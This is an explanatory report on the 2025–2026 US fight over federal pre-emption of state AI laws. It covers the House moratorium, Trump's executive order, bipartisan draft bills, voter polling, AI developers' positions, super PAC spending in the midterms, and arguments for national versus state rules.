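### From a moratorium to an executive order

The House of Representatives passed the first attempt to block state AI laws on 22 May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models or automated decisions, with some exceptions. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known that the moratorium was in it.

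Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority only if its provisions concern spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety, then abandoned it because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

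The vote greatly overstates senators' support for state regulation, because the moratorium was certain to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to add preemption language to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December.

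On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes as the test case in court. Six months later, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

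### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

In 2026 the proposals went from only blocking state laws to replacing them. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

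By September, Senate negotiators were discussing much stronger federal regulation in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The power to block models was close to what Amodei had asked for in June.

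On 29 September, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs before the election.

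In early December 2026, there was still no federal law blocking state AI rules and no national standard to replace them. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election to leave the different state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. A bill creating that standard would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Democrats would therefore have to offer Republicans a concession, and the obvious one is pre-emption, which would block state AI laws.

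### What voters said about pre-emption

Barring states from regulating AI was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Only 16% of likely voters supported it, while 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Even among Republicans, support for barring the states was 20%.

The other polls, in the second, third and last rows of the table, come from *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by the campaign group Public Citizen, which opposes pre-emption.

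| What the question was about | Would block state laws | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate AI (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 16% | 70%, including 50% only until Congress acts |
| Adding pre-emption to the defence bill (YouGov for the Institute for Family Studies, November 2025) | 19% | 57% |
| A moratorium on state AI regulation (Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, May 2025) | Less than half as many as opposed it | Nearly 60% |
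| Banning state laws that protect children online (same poll) | – | 81% |

Mentioning children raised opposition to blocking state laws by more than 20 points in the same poll. Some of that increase probably came from the format, since the 81% who opposed it did so by agreeing with a statement. The statement also covered children's online safety and privacy in general, so people may have been thinking of social media. Someone could oppose blocking those laws and still want Congress to set the rules for frontier models.

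The defence-bill question has a different problem, because a person might oppose adding AI rules to a military spending bill but accept the same rules in a separate bill. About a quarter of respondents took neither side. Trump voters opposed the idea by 43% to 25%, so nearly a third of them had no position on a measure their party's leaders were trying to pass.

Supporters of pre-emption usually warn about a "patchwork" of fifty different laws. A poll question that used this word would probably find more support, because the word describes the problem that pre-emption solves without mentioning the protections people would lose. The AI Policy Institute's result gives some idea of how many people the argument could persuade. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% would let states regulate only until Congress acts, so one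 could equally add them to the 16% and conclude that 66% would eventually accept a single federal rule. Voters clearly reject blocking the states while Congress does nothing, but they may well accept pre-emption as part of a federal law, depending on what that law requires.

### What the developers wanted

OpenAI asked for pre-emption before the House voted on it. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. This would have replaced binding state rules with an arrangement that companies could leave. Google also asked that month for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier models.

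Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In *The New York Times* in June 2025, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", arguing that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze. He objected to blocking state laws without a federal replacement, and proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede them. Investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, became major funders of the campaign for a single set of national AI rules.

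According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all preferred US-led rules to a patchwork of state ones. OpenAI had also begun to support state laws that matched one another, as a step towards a federal law.

The companies agreed on a national standard but differed greatly over what states would get for giving up their laws. Constantin reports that all three company heads wanted a body that could restrict access to models judged too dangerous, but disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Under Amodei's plan, a state that gave up a transparency law would get much stronger protection against catastrophe, because the federal government could block releases. OpenAI's June blueprint would give the state federal testing, but the testers couldn't block a release.

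### Religious arguments about who should regulate

The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 and Pope Leo's encyclical both call for regulation, but neither specifies whether it should come from Washington or the states. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, six committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops sent Congress a letter of ethical principles for AI, asking legislators to protect human dignity, families and the poor. Those principles could support a strong federal law or strong state laws.

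The Catholic principle of subsidiarity favours the smallest body that can do a job well. It is a strong argument against a moratorium that stops states from protecting people while the federal government offers no protection of its own. It is a much weaker argument against federal testing of frontier models, which a small state could hardly carry out. A Catholic legislator could therefore consistently have opposed the 2025 moratorium and supported the September 2026 Senate draft.

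Religious and social conservatives also had a practical reason to defend state laws, since several states had used them to protect children online. The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative think tank that commissioned the YouGov poll, opposed pre-emption partly for this reason. Its opposition made it harder for Republican leaders to present the issue as a choice between business and the left.

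### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and investors paid for campaigns on both sides. They mostly used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself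 gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections, but the donation may still free up other donors' money for campaigns.

| Spending | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, all primaries | $50.7 million | Mostly on races whose outcome was in doubt |
| Public First, for Alex Bores in New York | About $15 million | He lost |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | More than $8.1 million | He lost |
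| Leading the Future, all general-election races | About $10 million | Mostly on safe seats |
| Leading the Future, for Darline Graham in South Carolina (part of the $10 million) | $4.8 million | She lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act. His race for the Democratic nomination took about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries, by Sledge's slightly lower count of $21.3 million. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money probably wasn't decisive, because Public First spent nearly twice as much and still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Other state legislators may still have learned from the spending that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of advertising against them.

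The networks then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the industry had realised how unpopular AI was becoming, and Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future had started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

A political committee's win record can be a poor guide to its influence, because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. The candidates it backed won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

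*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. These combined results are weaker evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, including on the most expensive loss, in Ohio. Most Republicans backed by either AI network also lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than either network's message.

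### One national rule or many state laws

The case for a national rule is strongest for frontier models. A company trains one model and offers it in every state, so California's legislature can in effect set rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote its members out. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons. A state can't negotiate with China, and American diplomats would find it harder to promise a common limit on AI if every state could set its own.

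Different state laws also cost money to follow, though less than one might expect from the number of laws. A company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents, for example, will usually also meet California's longer one. The serious costs arise when two states have incompatible requirements or define the same term differently. California's and New York's frontier AI laws are similar, so developers faced only small differences between them. The differences are likely to be a bigger problem for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, where states may regulate many different practices.

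The best argument for state action is that Congress may take decades to act, or never act. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. By 2018 every state had one, and Congress still had not passed a general equivalent. State laws can also lead to better federal ones. California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, and when Congress later set national standards, it let California keep stricter ones.

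State laws also give companies a reason to support a federal standard, because a company facing several different laws may prefer a single one, even a strict one. A moratorium removes that reason. If a federal law would protect people twice as well as the state laws it replaced, and protection is all that matters, blocking the states first is worth it only if Congress is more than 50% likely to pass that law. Congress's record since May 2025 suggests a much lower chance.

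A bill that blocks state laws and creates a federal standard at the same time should be judged differently, mainly on whether its rules are stronger than the ones it removes. It also needs safeguards in case the federal rules become outdated or an administration declines to enforce them. The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan draft is a partial safeguard, because states would regain their powers if Congress didn't renew the block. But three years is a long time for AI, and a state that saw a new danger in 2027 would have to wait to act.

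### Children, data centres and catastrophe

Child safety mattered more than catastrophic risk in the politics of the 2025 moratorium. Blackburn's worries about child safety helped defeat the compromise, and her state had also passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Trump's order then called for a federal law that would leave child-safety laws in place. In the midterms, voters were reacting mainly to data centres. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about them shaped key races, and Stan notes that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which concerned local building projects rather than dangerous models.

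Exempting child-safety laws makes pre-emption easier to pass but doesn't protect state laws meant to prevent catastrophe. It may even put them at greater risk, because it removes the objection most voters share. The June 2026 draft applied to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law requiring developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks seems to fit that description better than one requiring chatbots to warn children about violent content.

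The largest election fight over AI was about frontier safety laws. Leading the Future spent more opposing Bores, who co-authored one, than it spent supporting Graham in its biggest general-election race. Voters who opposed pre-emption to protect children were also protecting laws on catastrophic risk, whether or not they had heard of them. It is unclear how many of those voters would still oppose pre-emption of frontier laws if Congress treated child-safety laws separately.
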